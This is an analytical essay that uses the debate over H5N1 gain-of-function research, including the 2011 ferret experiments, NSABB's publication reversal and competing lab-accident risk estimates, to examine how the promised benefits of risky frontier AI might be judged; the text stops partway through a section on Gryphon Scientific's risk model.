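# Judging the promised benefits of risky frontier AI: lessons from dual-use research

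## What dual-use research is and how its risks and benefits are weighed

Dual-use research is research that scientists do for legitimate purposes but that other people could use to cause harm. Taken literally, that definition covers nearly all of science, so policy has focused on a narrower class called *dual-use research of concern*. This is life-science research done for good ends whose results or products someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) takes "readily" to mean that the results could be used for harm with "no, or only minor, modification". People with the relevant expertise must also see a non-trivial likelihood that the research will produce such results, which excludes dangers that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

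*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger properties. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) says that "gain of function", in its broad sense, covers any mutation that confers a new or enhanced ability, and that such changes often happen in nature. Much gain-of-function research is not high-risk, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out. The dispute is over research that makes pathogens more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter.

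The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is the US panel that advised on the disputed experiments. Its *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) traces the prominence of the phrase "gain-of-function research" to two groups that engineered bird flu viruses able to spread between mammals through the air. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the current US definition of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. To qualify, the work must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, resistance to drugs or the reconstruction of an extinct agent, and it must be capable of causing significant harm to society.

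The same finding can help both a vaccine maker and an attacker. Suppose a laboratory finds which mutations let a virus escape the antibodies that a vaccine produces. A vaccine maker can use the finding to choose a better strain, and health officials can look for those mutations in samples from farms and hospitals. An attacker learns which changes defeat the vaccine. The modified virus can also escape by accident. Specialists call protection against accidents biosafety, and protection against theft and misuse biosecurity. The risk of accidents may be easier to estimate than the risk of theft and misuse, according to *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis that the US National Institutes of Health commissioned.

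Software can also be dual-use. *Governance strategies for biological AI* (Lu and Lewis, 2025) describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model that normally penalised toxic molecules. When its developers changed it to reward toxicity instead, it generated more than 40,000 highly toxic molecules.

### The parallel with frontier AI and its limits

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, so which models count changes over time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what systems can do and sets no fixed threshold for their size or the computing power used to train them.

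Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, see a "ready parallel" between dual-use research of concern and the problem of keeping AI's benefits while preventing its misuse. They write about AI for biology, but the parallel applies to AI more broadly. In both fields, a few people decide to take a *catastrophic risk*, a chance of harm on the scale of a pandemic or worse, up to human extinction. The risk falls on everyone, and the people who take it defend it by pointing to future benefits.

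Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes almost the same case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, but he also lists loss of control over AI systems, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks. He would build it anyway because abstaining either deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. He adds that society must have a say in how people use the technology. The biologist David Relman, whom Selgelid quotes, made that last point more sharply to his own field, calling it unethical to put the public at risk and then consult only scientists.

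AI differs from pathogen research in ways that mostly make it harder to judge. A pathogen experiment usually promises knowledge about one virus or a family of them. For AI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives an explicitly incomplete list of possible benefits in agriculture, clean technology, education, finance, medicine and transport. With so many possible benefits, a developer can defend a risky model by naming one that a much weaker model could provide.

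Frontier AI is also funded differently from pathogen research. The American government can stop much pathogen research by refusing to pay for it, and its 2026 ban covers only federal funding. Frontier AI developers get their money from customers and investors, so the government has no grant to withhold. Their revenue also depends on whether the benefits are judged to justify the risk.

AI also has more than a billion users, many of whom already benefit from it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Halting all AI would therefore take away benefits people already have, whereas halting a pathogen experiment mostly deprives the public of possible future benefits. This is a real argument for keeping existing models, but a weaker one for building the next model, whose benefits have to be counted separately.

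### Six questions for a promised benefit

A *risk-benefit assessment* is a structured comparison of an activity's expected harms and expected gains, made to inform a decision about it. When NSABB planned one for gain-of-function research, it wanted to know which good outcomes might follow, how probable and how large they were, and when they could realistically arrive. It also asked for a study of any *safer alternative*, another way to gain all or part of the same benefit at lower risk, and of what would follow from not doing the work at all. Selgelid adds fairness and the quality of the evidence. Together these give six questions:

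- How large is the benefit, in lives, income or some other unit that people value for its own sake?
- How likely is it, given everything else that has to go right?
- How soon would it arrive?
- Who would receive it?
- Does it need the risky activity, or would a safer alternative do?
- What evidence supports the answers?

Nicholas Evans, an ethicist whose work Selgelid reviews, points out that a scientific finding improves health only in places that have the hospitals, disease surveillance, manufacturers and political will needed to apply it. These vary greatly between countries.

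We can apply these questions to Amodei's hope for medicine. He describes an enormous benefit and gives a fairly definite date. But he says only that it "could" happen, without giving a probability, and he doesn't say which patients would get the cures or whether the cures require models more dangerous than today's. Anyone deciding whether to train such a model would need to know these things.

Evidence presented for a benefit often shows only a related result. A *surrogate measure* is an easily measured result, such as a benchmark score, used in place of the benefit people care about. In the bird flu experiments, results in ferrets were used in place of results in humans. Lu and Lewis note that the output of AI models in biology needs extensive follow-up, usually in a laboratory. A high score for protein design is therefore several steps away from a treatment, and a drug can fail at each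 step.

Where evidence is thin, the decision may depend on the *burden of proof*, the rule that determines which side must supply evidence and who loses if it is missing. In Selgelid's account, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his co-authors would treat creating potential pandemic pathogens as unjustified unless an objective, quantitative assessment proves otherwise, which puts the burden on the researchers. Arturo Casadevall and colleagues reply that the benefits of new knowledge may be distant and hard to predict, and that an assessment should not underestimate them for that reason. A blanket rule of caution does not settle the matter either. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a rule against every action with serious possible dangers also forbids inaction, since the neglected research might have stopped a disaster.

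### Expected value and discounting

Expected value combines size and likelihood by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Selgelid gives an invented example about H5N1 bird flu. Without gain-of-function research, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. With the research, there is a 50% chance of having control measures that cut the toll of a natural pandemic to 40 million. But the research adds a small chance of a pandemic caused by accident or misuse.

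| Outcome if the research goes ahead | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic, no new control measures | 5% | 100 million | 5,000,000 |
| Natural pandemic, effective new measures | 5% | 40 million | 2,000,000 |
| Accident or misuse, natural type of strain, no new measures | 0.6% | 100 million | 600,000 |
| Accident or misuse, natural type of strain, effective new measures | 0.4% | 40 million | 160,000 |
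| Accident or misuse, more dangerous strain, no new measures | 0.06% | 2.5 billion | 1,500,000 |
| Accident or misuse, more dangerous strain, effective new measures | 0.04% | 1 billion | 400,000 |
| No pandemic | 88.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 9,660,000 |

In expectation, the research saves 3 million lives in natural pandemics and causes 2.66 million deaths through accidents and misuse, a net gain of 340,000 lives. This margin is fragile because it would disappear if the chance of effective measures against a natural pandemic were 44% instead of 50%, with the accident figures unchanged.

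*Discounting* means reducing the weight of a claimed benefit, and people do it for two separate reasons. The step from 50% to 44% discounts for uncertainty, because the benefit may never come. Discounting for time gives a benefit less weight because it comes later, even if it is certain to come. At a rate of 3% a year, a life saved in twenty years counts for about 55% of a life saved today. Whether to apply any such rate is an ethical question that, as Selgelid observes, no risk-benefit assessment can answer. A person can refuse to discount future lives for time and still give a speculative benefit almost no weight. An analyst who raises the yearly rate out of distrust for a forecast confuses the two kinds of discounting, and gives too little weight to benefits that are certain but slow to arrive. Even without a discount rate, delay can reduce the benefit itself, since a vaccine that arrives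 after the pandemic saves nobody from it.

Selgelid doubts that we should always choose the option with the higher expected value. He imagines a die roll that wins $20,001 on five faces and loses $100,000 on the sixth. The expected gain is 83 cents, and almost everyone without millions to spare would refuse the bet. Similar reluctance could justify refusing research that might kill 2.5 billion people. But the most cautious rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is too cautious because it ignores how unlikely that outcome may be.

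The calculation also needs a complete list of outcomes, with a probability for each. Selgelid thinks this is unrealistic even for pathogens, because nobody can predict what a malevolent actor will do. For frontier AI, *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many potential harms have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined. A table like the one above would therefore omit an unknown number of outcomes.

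### What the risky activity adds

In Selgelid's example, only the risky research can produce the control measures. Suppose instead that spending the same money on safer research had a 20% chance of producing them. Expected deaths without the risky work would then fall to 8.8 million, 860,000 fewer than with it, so abstaining would be the better choice. The *counterfactual benefit* is the part of a benefit that would be lost or delayed if the risky activity did not go ahead. Lipsitch and his colleague Alison Galvani wanted gain-of-function studies judged this way, by their extra benefit over safer approaches. Selgelid accepts the comparison but cautions that a safer study that achieves less is not automatically better.

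*Marginal risk* is the risk that one actor adds to what others already impose, and its size depends on the baseline. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) measured how the risk of this research differed from that of research on unmodified pathogens. For biological AI, Pannu and colleagues ask what risk a model adds beyond existing tools such as internet search engines.

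A developer who wants a risk to look small can argue that its marginal risk is low, because if rivals are building the same model, one more company adds little danger. But those rivals would also deliver most of the benefits, so the company's marginal benefit shrinks too. In Amodei's case for building AI, if authoritarian powers would develop it anyway, the cures may well arrive without Anthropic. The company can then claim only to change who controls the technology and how carefully they build it. That could matter a great deal, but it is much harder to measure than a cure.

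Small increases in risk also add up across studies. NSABB asked for an estimate of the combined risk from similar studies at several sites, and asked whether pursuing some studies would lead to more of them.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

Lu and Lewis object to the habit of weighing aggregate risks against aggregate benefits. They think it leads officials to focus on limiting damage, removing the worst risks while preserving as much of the benefits as possible, and to neglect pursuing the benefits the public most wants. Their examples include new antibiotics and treatments for ultra-rare diseases, which markets may offer too little incentive to develop. They want governments to invest directly in such areas and involve the public in the hard choices.

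Totals also leave out how benefits and harms are distributed, which Selgelid discusses under the heading of justice. The figure of 9.66 million deaths would be the same if every life saved were in a rich country and every life lost in a poor one. The bioethicist Alta Charo, whom he quotes, expects the benefits of gain-of-function research to go disproportionately to people who are better off or live in wealthier countries, because they have better access to healthcare. Concerns of this kind lead the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to argue that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, and that others may override it only within a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed.

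If Hansson's rule were absolute, it could rule out a scientific enterprise that helps the vast majority of people enormously but a few hardly at all. Selgelid therefore treats it as a matter of degree, so that imposing a risk becomes more acceptable the more its sponsors protect vulnerable people, share the benefits widely and compensate those who are harmed. Even this softer standard is hard for frontier AI to meet, because people who have never used a model face the same risk of catastrophe as the shareholders of the company that built it.

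## The 2011 bird flu experiments and the benefits claimed for them

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that doctors first found in people in 1997. It seldom infects humans and hardly ever passes between them, but by early 2012 about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died. The true death rate may be lower, since mild cases often go undiagnosed. Virologists disagreed about whether H5N1 could ever spread through the air between mammals. In 2011 two groups showed that it could, by altering the virus until it passed between ferrets without direct contact. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

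Early accounts made the result sound deadlier than it was. According to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), the journal *Science* wanted the final paper to make clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. It killed ferrets only when researchers gave them extremely high doses directly.

### The dispute over publication

NSABB reviewed both papers in the autumn of 2011, before any journal had published them. Its members unanimously advised the authors to publish the general finding but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In a January 2012 article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they argued that governments could prepare better if they knew that H5N1 might adapt to mammals, but that publishing the methods would do more harm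 than good.

That same month, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants together in Geneva. They preferred full publication, partly because they saw no workable way to share the details with every health official who needed them while still keeping them secret.

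NSABB met again at the end of March and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some clarifications. The majority now thought that the papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term and might improve surveillance. It also feared that censorship would damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone misuse the virus and doubted that health officials could make much use of the paper soon.

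Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* (2012) that the board had come to better understand the work's public health value. Its members had also seen unpublished field data and received a classified briefing, so outsiders could not check all the evidence behind the change. The board's options had also narrowed. According to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015), members learned at the March meeting that redacting the papers would trigger export controls and that sharing the details selectively was not feasible. This left a yes-or-no decision, so members who still preferred December's compromise could no longer vote for it.

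The vote is therefore weak evidence that the benefits were large. It is even weaker evidence that the experiments were worth doing, because the board was deciding only whether the results should be published. The viruses already existed, so refusing publication would not have undone the risk taken in making them.

The US National Institutes of Health had funded both studies, and its director, Francis Collins, accepted the advice in April. In his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), he wrote that the information had "clear value" for preparedness. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2012 and Fouchier's in *Science* in June. The pause, planned for 60 days, lasted about a year.

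### Proof that a pandemic was possible

The most immediate benefit was learning that H5N1 was biologically capable of spreading between mammals. Arturo Casadevall, who sat on NSABB during the dispute, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that nobody knew this before the experiments. The board considered this knowledge important even in December 2011, when it wanted to withhold the details of the experiments.

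However, the finding saves lives only if it leads a government to take H5N1 more seriously and keep vaccines ready, and a pandemic then comes that those vaccines work against. Kawaoka argued that the first part of this had happened. He told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, in *Experts call for alternatives to 'gain-of-function' flu studies* (2014) that some experts had thought H5N1 would never cause a pandemic and that stockpiles were unnecessary. Governments have to keep deciding whether to replace vaccines as they expire, and he wanted them to base those decisions on scientific facts.

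Lipsitch and Galvani replied in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) that the United States had already stockpiled tens of millions of doses of H5N1 vaccine. They called it an exaggeration to credit the experiments with a policy that was justified without them. They have the better argument on stockpiles, because the experiments made a difference there only if some government would otherwise have let its stockpile lapse. Kawaoka's only evidence for this was that some experts saw no need for a stockpile.

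The finding also did not show how likely a pandemic was. Participants at the WHO meeting noted that the studies gave no estimate of the chance that such changes would occur in nature. The epidemic modeller Christophe Fraser said that this chance was still impossible to calculate at a December 2014 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). An official who knows that a pandemic is possible, but not whether the yearly chance is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, has little basis for changing the size of a stockpile.

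### Better surveillance of wild viruses

Surveillance teams collect viruses from animals and patients to see how the viruses are changing. When the pause ended, Fouchier said that knowing which mutations let H5N1 spread between mammals should help these teams, Scientific American reported. They could look for the same mutations in wild viruses and give early warning.

For this to save lives, the mutations must have the same effect in wild strains as in the laboratory strain. Someone must sample the right animals and sequence the virus in time. Officials must then act on the warning, and their response must stop the virus.

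In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Galvani raised doubts about most of these steps. Their main scientific objection was that a mutation's effect depends on the other genes around it, which is called epistasis. When other researchers put mutations from the ferret experiments into a more recent H5N1 strain, it did not gain the expected ability to attach to human-type receptors. Fouchier's own laboratory had seen the same problem in 2010, when mutations known to make some flu viruses more dangerous did not make the 2009 pandemic strain more dangerous.

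A list of worrying mutations can therefore cause false alarms and miss dangerous viruses. NSABB's dissenters warned in 2012 that the list might distract surveillance teams from more important changes in nature. At the 2014 workshop, one participant suggested that if scientists had found the 2009 pandemic strain in animals first, they might have dismissed it as unlikely to spread.

Sampling was also sparse, and the data came out late. Lipsitch and Galvani counted more than 1,580 reported outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu between 2008 and 2013, almost all of them H5N1, involving over 5 million birds. Over the same period, a major public database received only about 1,400 complete or partial H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were more than eight months old by the time they became available. Lipsitch and Galvani also doubted that officials would act on a warning. Most of China's live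 bird markets stayed open even though H7N9, another bird flu, was already infecting people there and could spread through the air between ferrets, so a worrying sequence from a bird was unlikely to prompt a stronger response.

The virologist Stacey Schultz-Cherry, whose institution helps WHO choose flu vaccine strains, accepted that nobody could yet predict a virus's behaviour from its genes, but she saw this as a reason to continue the experiments until such predictions were possible. Fouchier told the workshop that critics were expecting a lot from papers that were published only in 2012 and whose follow-up work had twice been stopped for long periods. He also said surveillance teams were already using tests from his research to study how viruses behave, as well as which mutations they carry.

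Fouchier's point about time is fair, but it means the benefit was still a hope. He and Kawaoka had said something similar in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (2012), written with Adolfo García-Sastre. They called the research "essential for pandemic preparedness" but added that its benefits "may or may not result in immediate applications". They were still planning experiments, including one to test whether the mutations predicted adaptation to mammals in general. The surveillance claim depended on a favourable result, so it should have been heavily discounted for uncertainty.

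### Earlier vaccines and drugs

Kawaoka's claim about vaccines was fairly modest. He argued that ferret experiments could help governments judge which H5N1 strains to prepare for, since many circulate and governments cannot afford a vaccine against each. Laboratories would then turn a chosen strain into a candidate vaccine virus, a safe version that manufacturers can grow. For the vaccine to help in a pandemic, manufacturers would have to produce it, it would have to match the strain that caused the pandemic, and people would have to receive it before the pandemic peaked.

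Lipsitch and Galvani doubted that a virus in nature would become transmissible in the same way as one in the lab, because each experiment explores only a few of the ways this might happen. They also cited vaccine developers who said they had made many vaccines without knowing in detail how the virus spreads.

Vaccine delivery was at least as doubtful. Philip Dormitzer of the vaccine maker Novartis told the 2014 workshop that the 2009 pandemic vaccine was the fastest ever produced and still arrived after the disease had peaked. Laurie Garrett of the Council on Foreign Relations added that the world had never delivered vaccines to poor people in any epidemic, and she expected most of humanity to get none of the benefits.

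The case for drugs was weaker. Kawaoka said that a later experiment, in which his group built a virus resembling the 1918 pandemic strain, strongly supported stockpiling antivirals. Lipsitch and Galvani replied, as before, that countries that could afford antivirals already had good reason to stockpile them.

Vaccine specialists disagreed about how useful gain-of-function research would be. Dormitzer thought it was not essential to current vaccine production but could become more useful as manufacturers relied more on genetic data. Peter Hale of the Foundation for Vaccine Research expected any benefit to be tiny and distant.

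Some of the disagreement arose because the term "gain of function" covers so much research. Vaccine makers depend on research, going back to the 1970s, into what makes some bird flu viruses so deadly. Laboratories remove that feature so that factories can grow the virus safely, and Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues (2014), in *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments*, count 26 H5 candidate vaccine viruses made this way. This benefit is real, but it did not require anyone to make H5N1 spread through the air. Citing it to defend the ferret experiments credits the riskiest work in the field with benefits that came from other research.

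Vincent Racaniello, a virologist who supported the experiments, thought his colleagues had defended them on the wrong grounds. Writing on virology.ws in 2014, he called it "an error" to stress surveillance and vaccines. He believed the real value was in learning how flu viruses become able to spread through the air. Three independent studies had pointed to the same physical property of one viral protein, which might be a better warning sign than any single mutation.

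This defence is more candid, but it makes the benefit even harder to weigh because, as Casadevall said, the value of new knowledge is hard to predict. Fraser told the workshop that basic science rarely has to justify itself by its benefits because its risks are usually very small, but these experiments were an exception.

### Could safer research have done the job?

Lipsitch and Galvani took their ethical test from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people written after the Second World War. The code requires an experiment to produce good for society that other methods cannot provide. The US health department already applied a narrower version to H5N1 work. It would fund an experiment to make the virus more transmissible only if no safer method could address "the same scientific question". Lipsitch and Galvani wanted such experiments compared with any safer way of gaining the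 same public health benefit.

The choice between these two tests nearly settles the dispute. Finding out which changes allow H5N1 to spread between mammals eventually requires testing a whole virus that can do it. But there are other ways to reduce flu deaths, including faster vaccine production, new antivirals and a universal vaccine that works against many strains. Lipsitch and Galvani also listed safer ways to study transmission, such as computer models, experiments on single proteins and comparisons of human and bird viruses. Many of these cost less, so researchers could test far more variants.

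Fouchier agreed that this research was important, but said it could never give firm answers without experiments on infectious viruses. Kawaoka warned that results from seasonal flu could be badly misleading, because H5N1 multiplies faster and attacks different organs.

Defenders of the experiments had a point, as a case in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) illustrates. A virologist named Sutton found that H7N9 sometimes spread between ferrets in neighbouring cages and acquired new mutations as it did, but this did not show that the mutations had helped it spread. In 2018 he proposed to test this by deliberately putting them into the virus. Lipsitch and Galvani had themselves conceded that fully understanding transmission would require studying intact viruses.

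The public was asked to accept the risk to prevent deaths, not to gain a full understanding of transmission. An experiment defended this way should be judged against other ways of preventing deaths. Evans makes a related point in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (2018), criticising US policy for overlooking how different experiments can serve the same values.

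Lipsitch and Galvani were less strict in judging the alternatives they favored. A universal vaccine was also only a promise in 2014, with many steps between early trials and lives saved. Its great advantage was that failure would waste money and time but could not start a pandemic.

### What the experiments have contributed since

The best evidence that the findings were useful comes from Cambodia, where 26 people caught H5N1 in 2013 and 14 of them died. Some of the viruses carried mutations that Kawaoka's group and others had linked to spread between mammals. Schultz-Cherry and colleagues, several of whom worked at WHO's flu centres, report that WHO's experts therefore prioritized one Cambodian strain as a candidate vaccine virus. They write that nobody would have had a reason to choose that strain without the gain-of-function data.

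The research did change a decision, because the mutations led the experts to give higher priority to a vaccine against that branch of H5N1. But they had already proposed the vaccine because human cases had risen and the new viruses differed from existing candidates.

Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) re-examined the episode in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* and judged that the expected benefits of such research had "yet to materialize". A matched vaccine takes at least three to six months to produce, too long to have changed the course of that outbreak, although the quick response may have brought a vaccine at least a month closer. Investigators later concluded that the virus had not spread between people and that the mutations had arisen inside patients after infection.

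A month could still be valuable in a real pandemic. Dormitzer cited an estimate that each week earlier that vaccine was available in 2009 would have prevented 300,000 to 430,000 cases in the United States. At that rate, four weeks would have prevented 1.2 to 1.7 million cases. The expected benefit of the Cambodian decision is that figure multiplied by the chance that this strain would cause a similar pandemic and that the vaccine would match it. Nobody knows that chance, but it was probably small.

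The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also routinely uses gain-of-function results in its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, a scoring system for ranking animal flu viruses. The scores take into account human infections, spread between laboratory animals and attachment to human-type receptors. The rankings help officials decide where to spend limited money, but the ferret studies are only one of the tool's sources. Earlier research had already linked many of the same mutations to attachment to mammalian cells.

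The outbreak in American dairy cattle was a much harder test of surveillance. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, describes research that traced the outbreak to a single jump from a bird to a cow in Texas in mid-to-late 2023. The virus then spread between cows for more than four months before anyone detected it, and cattle shipments probably carried it to other states. Knowing which mutations are dangerous helps only after somebody sequences virus from the infected animals. Once researchers had the sequences, they could recognise mutations linked to adaptation to mammals, so earlier laboratory work did help them interpret the outbreak.

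The Los Angeles Times published an argument that restrictions on gain-of-function research had hampered the fight against H5N1. The restrictions may have kept scientists from learning some things about the virus, but they do not explain why it spread unnoticed in cattle for months.

Kawaoka's laboratory contributed directly to the response by testing a virus from an infected Texas dairy worker. The virus spread through the air between ferrets, though inefficiently, and killed every infected animal, according to UW–Madison (2024). This was a natural virus, and Lipsitch and Galvani had never asked for extra restrictions on studying natural viruses. The worker had mild symptoms and recovered fully, so the result also shows that a surrogate measure, in this case illness in ferrets, can differ greatly from illness in people.

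Fifteen years after the experiments, nobody can forecast whether H5N1 will start to spread between people. The virologist Angela Rasmussen wrote in *How to Cause a Bird Flu Pandemic* (2026) that it might become capable of causing a pandemic tomorrow or never, because there are "too many variables and not enough prior knowledge". Supporters of the research can blame its repeated interruptions, which now include the July 2026 US ban, but there is no way to tell from the record whether uninterrupted work would have done better.

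Safer methods have since improved. Bloom (2024), in *Deep mutational scanning of H5 hemagglutinin to inform influenza virus surveillance*, used pseudoviruses, harmless particles that carry a flu protein but cannot spread as a flu virus does. The study measured how each of the more than 10,000 possible single changes to the main surface protein of H5 viruses affected several traits relevant to pandemic risk, including whether antibodies still recognise the virus. Earlier experiments had measured only a handful of these changes. Surveillance teams can use the results to spot strains that existing candidate vaccines may not match. The method cannot show whether a whole virus would spread between animals, so it does not replace everything that Fouchier and Kawaoka did. Because it arrived more than a decade after their experiments, it is a stronger argument against repeating them today than against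 having done them in 2011.

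## The US funding pause and the risk-benefit study of 2014 to 2016

In 2014 the public learned of a series of safety failures in US government laboratories, involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1. That October the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. It also asked scientists with existing grants or private funding to pause such experiments voluntarily.

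Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) wrote in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that about 18 National Institutes of Health (NIH) projects might fall under the pause. Surveillance, vaccine development and most tests on natural viruses could continue. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reported that officials had exempted several studies, some on MERS, within a few months.

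The administration wanted to use the pause to write a lasting policy. It asked NSABB for advice, and NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's report, dated December 2015, was 1,001 pages long.

### Two calculations of the accident risk

While Gryphon's study was being planned, two sides published estimates of how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought verbal arguments had settled nothing, so they offered a sample calculation with three parts: the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus, the chance that the infection then spreads worldwide, and the number of people it would kill.

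For the first part, they used US records of laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The records showed four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four containment levels, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. (Records from one NIH institute suggested a higher rate, about 1% a year for each full-time worker.) Simple models put the chance that an infection would spread worldwide at 5% to 60%. Multiplying this by the 0.2% rate gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% a year that one laboratory doing this work starts a pandemic.

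Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new strain would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. In a population of 7 billion, that gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article prints the range as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the 2 million appears to be an error, because the totals that follow fit a figure near 17 million. They finally estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

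They invited others to challenge these numbers. Fouchier did so in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same US records, adjusted them for his own laboratory in Rotterdam, and concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker there less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, which breaks down as follows.

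| Fouchier's adjustment | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections (the records had none, so he used "less than one") and only his ten staff | 14 | US records, which averaged 34 people per laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Trials of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Studies of the drugs |
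| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some clinical support |
| Quarantine | 100 | Assumption that a worker's contacts fall from about 100 to one or none |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Assumption, based on ferrets |

The records, vaccine trials and drug studies account for a factor of about 200. The remaining factor of 200,000 comes from round numbers that Fouchier chose. He acknowledged that nobody had measured how well individual safety measures work, and he called his choices conservative.

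Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary and also objected to the two factors of 100. From clinical data, they estimated that vaccines and drugs make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, and only if someone notices the infection in time. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice, since many workers in the original records were already vaccinated or promptly treated. Under a standard statistical rule, zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is hardly lower than the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had started with.

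Their most damaging objection was that some accidents bypass every safeguard at once. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had sent dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know what it contained. A lab's sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff do not protect people in the next building. Fouchier had multiplied the factors together, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, even perfect quarantine would cut the average spread only tenfold.

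Fouchier was right that a well-equipped laboratory is safer than an average one, and his critics agreed that a full assessment should account for extra safeguards. But a funding policy applies to every laboratory that might do the work. In a later exchange with another critic, Fouchier (2015) pointed out that many of these safety arguments apply equally to research on natural pathogens. This is a good reason to measure only the risk that altering a virus adds, as Gryphon set out to do.

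The two sides also disagreed about how well ferret results apply to people. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people, though in 2011 he had called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this doubt reduces the benefits too. If only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains are dangerous to people, the risk falls to a quarter, which is still very large, but health officials who rely on the ferret results would target the wrong virus three times out of four. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, whom Selgelid cites, had argued the converse, that anyone who distrusts ferret results as evidence of benefit should also distrust them as evidence of risk.

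Both sides are right that the same doubt applies to the risks and the benefits. But Lipsitch and Inglesby go too far in suggesting that it might eliminate the benefit, because a warning that is right one time in four can be well worth having if responding to it is inexpensive.

The estimated risk of an accident largely determines how much benefit the research needs to offer. Even if an escaped virus killed 1.6 billion people, Fouchier's probability implies about one expected death every twenty years, which almost any benefit would justify. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, the work would have to save about 2,000 more lives per laboratory each year than the safer research it displaced.

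### Gryphon's model of accidents

Gryphon compared altered viruses with their natural ("wild-type") versions, partly because many of the safer alternatives use natural viruses. Casagrande, who led the study, described a three-stage model. The first stage used fault trees, which are diagrams of how equipment failures and human errors can combine to let a virus out. Gryphon ran these many times on a computer, drawing inputs at random from plausible ranges. The second stage simulated whether an infection outside the laboratory would die out or escape local control. The third estimated illnesses and deaths if it spread worldwide.

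The second stage depends on how many people the average patient infects and on how evenly the disease spreads. Most people with SARS or MERS infect nobody and a few infect many, so a single infection usually doesn't start an outbreak. Flu spreads more evenly and is harder to stop. But only a small minority of simulated accidents with the most contagious flu viruses caused a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks became pandemics.

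The added risk depended heavily on which virus researchers altered and how:

- For bird flu, greater transmissibility was the only change that raised the risk, because natural strains spread too poorly between people to cause a pandemic.
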